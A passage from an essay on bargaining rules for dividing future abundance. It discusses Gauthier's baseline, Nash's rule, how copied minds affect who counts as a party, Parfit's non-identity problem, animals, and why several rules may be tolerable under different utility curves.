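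Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, agrees with Gauthier that an unfair starting position is likely to carry over into the outcome. But he objects that Gauthier postulates the rights people start with, when a theory of morals by agreement ought to have people agree on those too. Under Gauthier's test, people also keep every advantage that comes from talent, and they must not make others worse off but don't have to help them. Someone who thinks justice requires more equality will reject Gauthier's baseline as firmly as A rejects B's.

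Abundance offers a partial solution. Suppose A and B each believe that 0.9 units of today's wealth rightly belongs to them. There is only 1 unit, so at least one of them must get less than they claim. After thousandfold growth, both claims could be met with less than 0.2% of the total, and every sensible division would leave each of them far better off than if they had the 0.9 units they claim today. A deal can therefore be a Pareto improvement from several disputed baselines at once. However, A and B would still have to divide the remaining 998 units, and growth would not satisfy a claim to a particular hill or a demand that B admit what he did.

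### Who is at the table?

Each of these rules also needs a list of the people whose gains count. People can't settle that list by unanimous agreement, because they would first have to know whose agreement they needed.

Copying is a problem here, as it was for Yampolskiy's private universes. If B makes nine copies of himself before the talks and all ten count as parties, Nash's rule cuts A's share from 149 units to 25. If he makes 999 copies, she gets 1.2 units, and an equal split would give her 1. The copies had nothing before, so almost any offer would be an improvement for them, and each can truthfully say that he wants as much as anyone else does. A would want to fix the list of parties before the copying starts, but a rule that excluded every mind created after a certain date would also exclude her grandchildren.

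Future people raise a deeper problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Any large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it has changed who exists. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented the railway or the car.

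Suppose people today can choose between two plans. The first gives each of them a score of 100 but uses up so many resources that people born in 300 years will score 20. The second gives people today a score of 99 and people born in 300 years a score of 90.

| | People alive today | People born in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Use resources quickly | 100 | 20 |
| Save some | 99 | 90 |

If the two plans lead to entirely different people being born, those who score 20 can't complain that saving would have made them better off, because they would never have existed if their ancestors had saved. If people today care only about themselves, they will unanimously choose to use resources quickly, and nobody who ever lives will be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most of us would still think they had chosen badly. If people today do care about their descendants, they may save, but then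 future people count only because present people happen to care about them.

The number of people also depends on our choices. Forethought points out that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On a view that values every additional happy life, the smaller families of the past century and a half have been an enormous loss. The people who were never born "can't complain about their nonexistence". A planner could try to include them by scoring non-existence at zero, so that anyone with a life worth living counts as better off for existing. But then every decision not to have a child would make someone worse off, which few people believe.

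Animals are somewhere in between. A hen in a cage has a present position, but it is so bad that a slightly larger cage would be a Pareto improvement for her. Chickens bred for meat live only a few weeks, so nearly every bird that could benefit from a reform hasn't hatched yet. Kinder farms might also raise other breeds. No chicken alive today would lose much if the reform never came. A cattle farmer and a vegetarian would also nominate very different people to bargain for the animals.

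### Any tolerable rule

People who put their hopes in abundance have a good reply to most of this, which is that it may not matter much which rule wins. The table shows how much of the largest possible gain a person gets from various shares of the 1,000 units, for three of the utility curves used for Drexler's two parties. As before, *c* is the amount a person holds, and each person starts with half a unit.

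| Units received | −1/*c* | ln *c* | *c* (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 39% | 1% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 5% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 75% | 15% |
| 500 | 99.95% | 91% | 50% |

If someone's wants are satisfied as quickly as in the first column, a twentieth of the total gives him 99% of the most he could ever gain. The three main rules are almost equally good for him. If his share under Nash's rule were 149 units, the same as A's, it would not be worth taking even a 0.24% risk of the talks collapsing to get an equal split. At the elasticity of 1.5 that Groom and Maddison estimated for Britain, 150 units would still give a person 96% of the largest possible gain.

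A believer and an atheist can therefore accept the same rule without agreeing on what is good, or even on why the rule is fair. Each only has to see that it gives them nearly everything they could have got from a rule they wrote themselves. Someone who thinks the baseline is unjust may accept the rule too, if correcting the injustice would only raise his share from 100 units to 150.

Not every rule is tolerable in this sense. Adding up raw scores left A with a single unit. Majority voting can be worse. Forethought warns that a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority hardly cares about it. A tolerable rule has to guarantee every party a reasonable share and the freedom to use it, and the list of parties has to be short enough for the shares to be worth having. Meeting these requirements still involves decisions about values, but far fewer than the valley's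 three owners would have faced without new wealth.

The reply is weaker for people with logarithmic utility. The three main rules give A between 75% and 91% of her largest possible gain, so she has some reason to argue over which is chosen, but little reason to fight. The reply hardly works for B, especially if he faces a rival who is equally insatiable and wants something incompatible.

Choosing a rule for a long series of decisions might help even these two. Munger and Vanberg quote Buchanan as saying that this puts people behind something like Rawls's veil, because they can't foresee how the rule will affect them each time. His argument is plausible for a constitution, but much less so for Drexler's single large division of wealth, where B and his rival could calculate in advance what each rule would give them.
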